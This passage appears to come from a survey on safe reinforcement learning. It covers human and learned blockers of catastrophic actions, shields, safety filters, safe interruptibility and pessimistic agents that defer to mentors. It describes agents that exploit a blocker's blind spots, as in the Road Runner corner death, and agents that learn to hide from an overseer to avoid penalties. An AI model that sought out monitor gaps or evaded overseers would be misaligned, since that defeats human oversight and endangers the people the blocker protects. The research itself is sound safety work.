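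In their lava grid, the program passes ordinary moves to the environment. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move and reports to the agent that it is still on the same square and has received a reward of −200 or worse. The agent gets no sign that anyone intervened. In a grid this small, the program can store every blocked move in a table, and the person can stop supervising once the agent has tried each catastrophic move once.

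The person's knowledge can be approximate. Suppose their estimate of every action's value is within β of the truth, and the program blocks any action they rate more than 2β below the best one. The program never blocks the best action, because errors of β in two estimates can make it look at most 2β worse than another. It also blocks every action whose true value is more than 4β below the best. In the original delivery example, the slow route was worth 3 more than the fast one, so the program would always block the fast route if the person's estimates were within 0.7 of the truth.

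Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simple game like Pong, after adding a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. A short program, rather than a person, blocked actions that would break this speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an unblocked agent performed almost as well as the blocked one, but its total reward over the whole run was about five times worse.

### A blocker trained on a person's decisions

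A table doesn't work when the states are images, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice. Saunders and colleagues replaced it with a classifier. At each step, a person looks at the current state and the action the agent proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. The program records every state, the proposed action and the person's decision.

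The blocker, a neural network, learns from these records to predict which actions the person would have blocked. Once it does well on examples held back from its training, it replaces the person. It stays in place for the rest of the agent's training, so it still protects against catastrophes when the agent explores at random or forgets what it has learned.

The network scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold the researchers choose. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also blocks many safe actions, which can prevent the agent from learning the task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

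Testing a blocker has the same statistical limits as testing a robot. If a blocker stops all 120 catastrophes in a held-out test, it could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar ones, by the rule of three. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test catastrophes without a miss. Both estimates assume that the agent's later catastrophes will resemble those in the test.

### Three Atari games

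Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. A blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Because a program's death in a video game does no real harm, the researchers had to choose which outcomes would count as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the final blocker |
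|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Another action of the agent's choice | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Agents with no oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that the overseers blocked at first and afterwards only penalised are a better comparison. They had far fewer catastrophes, but they kept having them in all three games. In Pong, the learning-rate test described earlier suggested that forgetting was the reason.

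Blocking could have made the games harder to learn, because the agent sometimes sees the result of an action it didn't choose. Saunders and colleagues saw no sign of this. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalised ones and reached higher scores.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. One of these had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, so it tried to go there as often as it could, and the blocker stopped it every time. This is strong evidence that the blocker works on new agents, but only for one very simple catastrophe, which a small network could learn to recognize from 120 examples. The results were worse in Road Runner, where there are many more ways to go wrong. The short conference version of the study, published in 2018, covers only the two games in which the scheme prevented every catastrophe.

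### A death the blocker had not seen

With the first Road Runner blocker, deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a way to die that looked unlike the examples in the blocker's training data. It ran along the top of the screen to a corner and waited there for the coyote.

Dying on Level 1 could raise the agent's score, as described earlier, so any death the blocker failed to prevent made the agent more likely to die that way again. The agent didn't need to know that the blocker existed. Random exploration led it into many slightly different situations, and the reward reinforced behavior that led to those in which the blocker failed. A blocker that makes very few mistakes on average can therefore still fail badly, because an agent that gains from the mistakes will keep returning to the situations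 that cause them.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting errors in their labels for the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. A few wrong labels had evidently caused many of the deaths. The retrained blocker still let through about 1,000 deaths in every 10 million frames, which would be intolerable if the deaths were real.

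### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate how long a person has to watch with a simple formula:

total time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts. The overseer therefore needed about 16,000 seconds (0.8 × 166 × 120), or a little over four hours, to provide them.

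The middle number was small only because the agent was still a beginner. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds

or about 110 days without a break. Rarity therefore starves the blocker of examples just as it starves the agent.

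The delivery robot would be a much harder case. It nearly hits a pedestrian on about one fast trip in 10,000. If each trip takes ten minutes, a supervisor who wants 120 examples would have to supervise about 1.2 million trips, which would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A cautious supervisor would also stop the robot in less serious situations. This would supply examples sooner, but some of them would be false alarms.

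An agent that learns quickly can make the shortage worse, because it soon stops attempting the catastrophes that the overseer needs to label. In Space Invaders, for example, the agent starts at the left of the screen, under the first of three barriers. After a few penalties for shooting that barrier, it stayed to the left of it and hardly ever went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect enough examples at all three barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or at the right of the screen.

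With that change, they labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours. At that speed, watching all 5 million frames of the agent's training would have taken 500 hours, although the conference version gives 125 hours. For Montezuma's Revenge, the game with the deadly obstacles, they estimated that overseeing an agent until it had reached all the rooms with dangerous ledges would take at least a year.

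Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) went further in *Look Before You Leap* to make catastrophes common while a person was labelling. They hid the penalties from the agent so that it wouldn't learn to avoid obstacles, and they often started it close to one. The person only had to recognise obstacles, at about 0.1 seconds per label, and finished labelling in three to five hours. This works well in a simulator, but on a street it would mean repeatedly sending a robot towards pedestrians without letting it learn to avoid them.

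Another way to save time is to learn more from each label. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) used an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. They expected this agent to visit a more useful range of situations while the person was labelling. They tested the approach in a small grid where stepping into water was the catastrophe, comparing the blocker trained on this agent's data with one trained on data from an ordinary policy-gradient agent.

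| Labelled steps | Catastrophes caught, planning agent's data | Catastrophes caught, ordinary agent's data | Overall accuracy, planning agent's data | Overall accuracy, ordinary agent's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 78% | 57% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

Prakash and colleagues' blocker caught an average of 98% of catastrophes by their own figures, compared with 98.5% for the other blocker, although they write that theirs caught more on average. Their blocker was more accurate because it stopped far fewer safe actions.

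They then trained agents with blockers that had learned from 1,000 labelled steps. The agent that began by planning had 22 catastrophes in the water grid, and the ordinary agent had 157. In a simpler grid with fire, the figures were 7 and 54. Much of the difference came from the planning agent's faster learning, since it also had fewer catastrophes when neither agent had a blocker (100 compared with 188 in the water grid). Blockers that caught at least 96% of catastrophes in a held-out test still let dozens through in training, probably because the agents reached situations that the test didn't cover.

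### Catastrophes that need an early warning

Saunders and colleagues chose locally avoidable catastrophes, which an overseer can prevent by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, moving the paddle up at the last moment is always enough, so the overseer doesn't need to play well. Losing a point is different, because the ball is often out of reach by the time it is about to go past, and the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

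Momentum creates the same problem for vehicles. Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but someone overseeing a fast car has to recognise the danger well in advance. A blocker that checks only the next action will allow each step towards the obstacle until no safe action is left.

Xu and colleagues' method looks further ahead. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to its actions. Before each step, the program uses this model to simulate up to ten steps of the agent's current policy, and a blocker checks each simulated state. If one looks catastrophic, a planner takes control and searches for a safer course. The program does not intervene if the agent's own policy would avoid the catastrophe, so the same position can lead to an intervention early in training and none later.

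They tested this in a simple world where a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version the puck can stop at once, and in the other it needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. They also adapted the scheme of Saunders and colleagues to these tasks, with the same blocker and planner but no ability to look ahead. It prevented catastrophes when the puck could stop at once, but not when the puck needed room to brake or in three other tasks with simulated robots. The version that looked ahead had almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than the alternatives in the robot tasks.

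Looking ahead only helps if the designers know roughly how far ahead to look, and Xu and colleagues set this distance separately for each task. Looking ahead also requires an accurate model. They trained theirs partly on 100,000 frames of random actions taken at the start of training, and random actions would be dangerous on a real vehicle.

### Keeping the person in the loop

The original plan was for the person to leave once the blocker was ready. In a 2020 interview, *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that a complete handover may be impossible in many settings. If an agent encounters some situations only late in training, either a person has to watch throughout or the program has to detect that the situation is new and call the person back. He added that even safety drivers can find it hard to spot a problem in time.

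Much recent work on robots and vehicles keeps the human supervisor and shortens the training instead. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle on Tianjin University's campus roads, among real pedestrians and cyclists. A driver could take over at any moment, and training lasted 100,000 steps, or two to three hours. The algorithm used no reward function. It learned to assign a high value to the driver's actions during a takeover and a low value to those the vehicle had been about to take.

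The driver took over less and less often until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Takeovers then rose sharply before falling again, and by step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the route alone. A blocker that had replaced the driver at step 40,000 would have had little relevant training when the traffic increased.

Li and colleagues also ran the method in a driving simulator. It crashed about 32 times in 50,000 training steps, with a person controlling the car for roughly 30% of those steps. Three standard algorithms trained without a person crashed between 7,000 and 45,000 times in a million steps, or about 370 to 2,300 times per 50,000. A person who drove the whole time crashed 23 times. Human oversight therefore prevented most crashes but not all, and some of the remaining ones may reflect the limits of the human driver.

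An overseer who has to guess what the agent will do next may react too late. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) draw the agent's predicted path on the screen so that the person can step in before the danger is close. The agent also learns more from each takeover, because they assume that the person's correction would have been better than the agent's action at both the current state and the next several predicted states. They have to limit how far ahead this assumption extends, because a turn that avoids an obstacle now may be wrong a second later.

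People take over from robots for reasons other than danger, and those reasons affect what a blocker learns from the takeovers. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of operating robots remotely supervised simulated ones on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. Depending on the person and task, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases. A blocker trained on records like these would learn to stop slow or clumsy behaviour along with dangerous behaviour, unless the overseers followed a stricter rule about when to intervene.

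Some systems automate routine help and leave emergencies to a person. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) uses a learned model to predict failures that would require someone to step in, and a recovery policy to avoid them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a program that decides at each stage whether a robot arm should follow its own policy, return to a demonstrated path or carry out a scripted plan. It also withdraws this help from time to time to check how well the arm does alone.

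Across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, a person controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54% under an established method that relies on human corrections. The trained arm succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 84%. The 0.77% counts only the steps on which the person was in control. Someone still had to be ready to take over, mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could get into unsafe positions. Training took between half an hour and a little over two hours per task, so one person could watch all of it, but no one could keep watch through the years of operation that some rare disasters take to appear.

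Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, trained a network to predict when a human operator would next take control of a robot whose hand has 16 motorised joints. The operator took control by pressing a pedal, following a fixed rule to step in only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or lose the object. Training then steered the policy away from situations where a takeover was likely, but the network itself never blocks an action.

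When the robot was learning to pull open a drawer, the operator ended up controlling 1.8% of steps with this method and 11.3% without the predictor. Yin and colleagues then disconnected the pedal, leaving the operator only an emergency stop, and the robot opened the drawer in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 without the predictor. They trained each method once per task with a single operator, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The predictor also learns that operator's sense of when a situation is too risky, so it may need adjusting for someone more or less cautious.

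## What an agent learns when its catastrophes are blocked

A blocker protects people only while it is running. If it fails or its operators switch it off, safety depends on the weight the agent itself gives to harm. The agent learned that weight without ever causing the harm, and the size of the weight depends on what the training program did each time it stopped a catastrophic action.

### Four ways to block an action

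Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the delivery robot. If the robot stops, it earns nothing at that step but can still earn 6 on the rest of the trip. If it drives on, it hits the pedestrian, which would end the trip and bring a penalty of 50,000. A blocker catches every attempt to drive on. (The example ignores discounting.)

A Q-learning estimate stops changing, on average, once it equals r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward for the step plus the value of the best action in the next state. For stopping, the sum is 0 + 6 = 6. For driving on, r and s′ depend on how the designers built the blocker.

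- If the program silently stops the robot but records that it drove on, the update uses the results of stopping. The estimate for driving on becomes 0 + 6 = 6, and the robot is indifferent between the two actions.
- If the program also subtracts a penalty p, the estimate for driving on becomes 6 − p. The gap between the two actions is p.
- If the intervention ends the episode, there is no next state, so the estimate becomes −p. The gap is p + 6, the penalty plus the reward the robot gave up.
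- If the program removes driving on from the menu, the robot never takes that action and never updates its estimate. The estimate keeps its initial value.

With a penalty of 20, the results are as follows.

| What the program does | Estimate for driving on | Estimate for stopping | Gap in favour of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the action silently | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Replaces it and subtracts 20 | −14 | 6 | 20 |
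| Subtracts 20 and ends the episode | −20 | 6 | 26 |
| Removes it from the menu (initial estimate 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Removes it from the menu (initial estimate 10) | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Nothing, so the collision happens | −50,000 | 6 | 50,006 |

The gap is how much reward the robot would give up to avoid driving on once the blocker is gone. The real penalty affects the gap only in the last row. With silent replacement, the two choices tie, but a robot that uses a neural network may come to prefer driving on here too, by generalising from the thousands of empty junctions it has crossed where driving on was the better choice.

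Designers could set p to 50,000, but the robot would then receive that penalty for every intervention, including false alarms. If only one in ten of the blocked actions would have hit someone, the robot learns a penalty for them that is ten times too large. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) instead bases the penalty on how much the program had to change the action. This makes the penalty smaller when a slight turn saves a person's life than when a hard swerve saves a traffic cone.

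If intervention ends the episode, the robot forgoes the reward from the rest of the trip. As with other early endings, that amount varies, and it shrinks to nothing near the end of the trip. If the rest of the trip would lose more than 20, the robot learns to trigger the blocker.

The result of silent replacement also depends on which action the program records. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the action that was executed. Each attempt to drive on then updates only the estimate for stopping, so the robot learns as little about driving on as if that action had never been available.

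### Shields and masks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a blocker, called a shield, from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre tank. Water can flow in at 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

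A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace unsafe choices afterwards. For replaced actions, Alshiekh and colleagues consider both adding a penalty and passing on the ordinary reward. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, though they did not test removing it. Without a penalty, unsafe choices are likely to be part of the agent's best policy, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will drop them. In one of their grid worlds, agents trained with the penalty also settled on a worse path than the best unpenalised agent.

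Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested action masking, which blocks actions by setting their probability almost to zero. They show that masking also stops a policy-gradient method from learning about the blocked actions. In their example, four actions start with equal scores and the agent earns a reward for the first. Ordinary training lowers the scores of the other three by equal amounts. If the third is masked, its score doesn't change, while those of the second and fourth fall. Once the mask is removed, the third action can therefore score higher than permitted actions that the agent tried and rejected.

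The agents gathered resources in a simple strategy game, with a mask that hid most invalid moves. They scored 40 on every map with the mask. Without it, their score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where they made about 150 invalid moves in a game of at most 200 steps.

Agents trained with penalties instead of a mask learned to avoid invalid moves at the expense of the task, and never averaged more than 1 point on the three larger maps. Invalid moves in this game only waste time, so the scores measure how much agents relied on the mask and not how much harm they would do.

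### Agents tested without their safety filters

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents and tested them with and without a program that overrides unsafe actions. The table shows success rates for agents trained with PPO and one type of override.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with overrides | Success without |
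|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the docking tasks, the program enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. Many of the 2D agents evidently came to rely on this enforcement, though this varied with the random seed. The penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with 1 for a crash, and Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties. The pendulum agents probably did not need to be taught safety separately because their ordinary reward already fell as the pendulum tilted.

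In every experiment, agents that trained without overrides and received penalties for real violations were among the best when tested alone. Outside a simulator, training agents this way would mean letting them cause actual harm.

An overseer can also show the agent what to do. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly between obstacles while a simulated expert took over whenever a collision seemed likely. The drone lost 5 points for each step under the expert's control and could earn at most 7 in any step. One version of the drone also learned to copy the expert's actions during takeovers.

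With the expert removed, the drone that had learned to copy it had no collisions, while the one that had only received penalties crashed in 42% of flights. A drone trained on real collisions crashed in 22.5%. The penalty-only drone had learned to avoid situations that led to takeovers, but not what to do in them, because the method did not update its policy from takeover steps.

The drone that copied the expert saw no collisions in training only because the researchers discarded the roughly 5% of episodes in which the expert failed to prevent one. Its perfect score comes from five rounds of tests on ten obstacle courses. Even if those 50 flights were independent, the result would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also trained a real drone, but considered it too dangerous to test without a human ready to take over.

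*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) trained teams of simulated robots to cross an area with obstacles. The safety filter uses a control barrier function, h, which here is the distance left before a robot enters a safety margin. The filter changes the robots' actions as little as possible while keeping h from shrinking faster than αh, where α is a constant. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the margin may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away at up to half a metre per second.

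They then removed the filter and tested each policy in 300 episodes.

| How the robots learned | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Only from the actions the filter let through | 8.0% | 100% |
| From those actions and from the filter's advice in invented near-collisions | 0% | 7.0% |

The SAC result is close to the silent-replacement case. The reward penalized collisions, but the filter prevented them all, so the robots never received the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing, in which the learner can't distinguish unsafe proposals that the filter turns into the same safe action.

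Learning only from executed actions worked much better with three robots, but it failed completely with 16 because the training data contained no crowded near-collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues invented such situations and trained the policy to copy what the filter would do in them, without any robot entering one. For robots that control their velocity directly, they prove that small copying errors don't build up. If a robot never exceeds its permitted approach speed by more than ν, it can cross into the margin by at most ν/α, however long it runs. For example, if α is 1 per second and the excess is at most 5 centimetres per second, the robot can cross into the margin by at most 5 centimetres.

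Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train with both a filter and a reward for proposing safe actions. They report that a humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tested this method on their own tasks, it did well with one robot but collided in 44% of episodes in the setting where their own policy had no collisions. The method was a competitor to theirs and was not designed for their team tasks.

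Copying an expert or a filter teaches an agent how to act near a catastrophe without teaching it how bad the catastrophe is. The drone and the robot teams could therefore behave safely in familiar situations and still have no sensible way to weigh a collision against a new kind of reward.

### Interruptions that leave no trace

People also interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to danger, such as maintenance, and don't want the agents to learn to resist. Orseau and Armstrong called this aim safe interruptibility in 2016, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes it as designing agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under Orseau and Armstrong's definition, an agent should learn a policy that would earn the most reward if nobody ever interrupted it again.

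Suppose operators recall the robot from the junction on half its fast trips. A completed fast trip earns 10, a recalled one earns 2, and the slow route earns 9 with no recalls. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that comes next, so its estimate for heading to the junction is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and it learns to take the slow route. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the operators allow it, so its estimate stays at 10 and it keeps heading to the junction.

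Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that Q-learning ignores a wide range of overrides if it records the executed action. It learns the policy that would be best if every action it chose were carried out. Methods that directly search for the policy with the highest total reward instead adapt to overrides. They can learn to propose actions that don't trigger an override, or to seek situations where overrides restrict them less, for example by hiding from the overseer.

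Operators want an agent to ignore a recall, but an agent that ignores a blocked collision learns nothing from it. In theory, Q-learning would still learn how bad collisions are, provided that some attempts go uninterrupted and the agent keeps trying every action. A blocker that catches every attempt prevents the collisions the agent would need to learn from.

Adding a penalty teaches the robot avoidance, but it also means the robot is no longer indifferent to interruption. The robot can avoid the penalty by stopping for pedestrians or by driving where the overseer can't see it. Hiding the overseer from the robot, as Abel and colleagues do in their lava grid, doesn't remove the incentive to evade it, because the robot only has to learn where penalties occur.

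Designers could leave recalls unpenalised and penalise every attempted catastrophe, whether or not the blocker caught it. The robot would then gain nothing by evading the blocker, but only if the designers can find the attempts that the blocker missed.

### Leaving the blocker on

If the filter that blocks catastrophes is never removed, the weight the agent gives to harm matters much less. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn its task without knowing about the filter and still eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the agent learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. With a permanent filter, safety also doesn't depend on a lesson that later training might erase.

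Keeping it has drawbacks, though. The main one for shielding, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that someone has to know in advance which actions are unsafe. The computing time can also grow quickly. For 20 robots, the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. Their filter also needed every robot's position and proposed action, so the robots would have to stay in constant communication.

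A permanent blocker can also fail, and the damage then depends on the agent's harm weight. Suppose a fleet of robots makes 5,000 trips a day and a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000. Robots trained by silent replacement are indifferent, so they try to drive on half the time. If the blocker misses one attempt in 1,000, the fleet hits someone about once in 11 years. Robots that try to drive on in only one encounter in 1,000 would hit someone about once in 5,500 years. If the blocker stops working for a day, the indifferent fleet has about a 22% chance of hitting someone, and the more careful fleet about a 0.05% chance.

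## Learning to avoid a danger without trying it

A blocker works only if someone can recognise a catastrophic action before it takes effect. Some researchers have instead designed agents that are careful about anything unfamiliar, including dangers nobody thought to list. Because such an agent has no experience of the catastrophe, it has to rely on a mentor the designers trust, a sound measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, or prior knowledge of how the world works, depending on the method.

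### Acting on the worst plausible world

Pessimism is the reverse of the optimistic exploration described earlier. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply it to an agent that, like AIXI, weighs many possible worlds by their probability. At each step, the agent keeps just enough of the most probable worlds for their total probability to exceed a chosen fraction, β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across those worlds.

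In the earlier example, the delivery robot can stay on its usual road, which gives a reward of 0.9 per step, or try an untested road that it thinks has a 5% chance of ending in a canal. If it maximises expected reward, it takes the untested road. A pessimistic robot with β at 0.99 has to consider both possible worlds, because the likelier one, where there is no canal, has a probability of only 95%. The untested road is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the robot stays on its usual road. If β is 0.9, the robot considers only the likelier world and takes the untested road.

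A pessimistic agent explores very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws from its beliefs one possible world and one possible description of how the mentor behaves. If the mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its best worst-case value is zero. The robot can then learn where the untested road leads if the mentor takes it.

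Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their safety result is that, for any event that has never happened before, an agent with a high enough β will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses an imagined world identical to the real one except that all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the imagined world less probable relative to the real one. With a high enough β, the imagined world stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes the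 event is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or defers.

The probability that the agent ever breaks this rule is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it gave the imagined world at the start. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β above 0.99999999.

The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it, as long as a program could detect it within a set computing limit. The mentor doesn't need to recognise it either, and only has to avoid causing it, which is easier than an overseer's task of blocking it. But the guarantee for an event ends once the event has happened. If the mentor drives along the pavement once, even without incident, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing so later.

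The agent isn't practical as written because it would have to update its beliefs about an enormous collection of worlds and plan for the worst of them at every step. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only when the collection is very simple. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

### A simpler pessimist

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

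If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever and otherwise expects the maximum reward, its expected value is 1 − (L + 1)p. It therefore hands over control when p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L is 999.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program could detect. Each extra bit of program length doubles the L required, so ten more bits multiply it by about 1,000. Their bound on how far the agent falls short of its mentors grows at least as fast as the square of L, so protecting against more complicated events can make learning much slower.

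Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor. To learn from the mentors, the agent also hands over control at random times, less and less often. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the schedule used in the proof, mentors would still be in control for about 70% of steps around step one million and 26% around step one billion. The agent is still impossible to compute exactly. They add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

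### Overestimating the chance of failure

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary neural network, called a safety critic, to give pessimistic estimates of the probability that an action will lead to failure. The critic learns from a signal that marks each failure when it happens. Its training also raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the agent's records. The critic therefore rates an action that the policy favours but the agent has rarely tried as more dangerous than the data alone suggest.

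Before each step, the program draws an action from the policy and checks the critic's estimate of it. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The program lowers the threshold when recent episodes have had more failures.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. The critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. An adaptation of Leave No Trace, the learned-reset method described earlier, also brought failures close to zero, but much later in training than the agent with the conservative critic.

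Even when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero, the agents failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Stricter limits also slowed learning of the task. In theory, if the limit tightens over time, total failures grow at most with the square root of the number of training steps, so training 100 times as long could produce up to ten times as many failures. That may be tolerable if a failure means a toppled block, but not if it means an injured pedestrian. The critic reduces the number of catastrophes an agent needs to experience, but can't reduce it to zero because the critic must be trained on some failures before it can generalise from them.

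### Asking for help

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs from all rounds, which is its overall probability of avoiding catastrophe.

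This objective is much stricter than requiring a good average. An agent that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.99% in each round loses only 0.0001 per round, but its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is just 37%. Plaut and colleagues want the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero.

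The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does, so in effect it copies the weight the mentor gives to harm. A robot whose mentor crosses busy junctions to save time will learn to do the same.

To avoid asking every time, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar, which they call local generalisation. If x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier one, then using the mentor's action from x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

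L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with the mentor's action for x. (L here is a constant that sets how quickly old answers become unreliable, and has nothing to do with the L in the golden handcuffs agent.)

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their example, each situation is a number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and knowing the safe action for one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but an agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections, and the small risks add up.

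For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. A wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. With 1,000 questions, the agent can learn the safe action for at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time, which adds up to about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million rounds is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

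The problem can be solved if the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough for an ordinary learner to learn when mistakes are harmless. For such a class, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking the mentor for help both fall towards zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

### How the agent decides that a situation is familiar

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weight of policies that would have given a different answer. In each round, it picks a policy from the list and considers that policy's action. It then searches its stored examples for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the algorithm asks for help.

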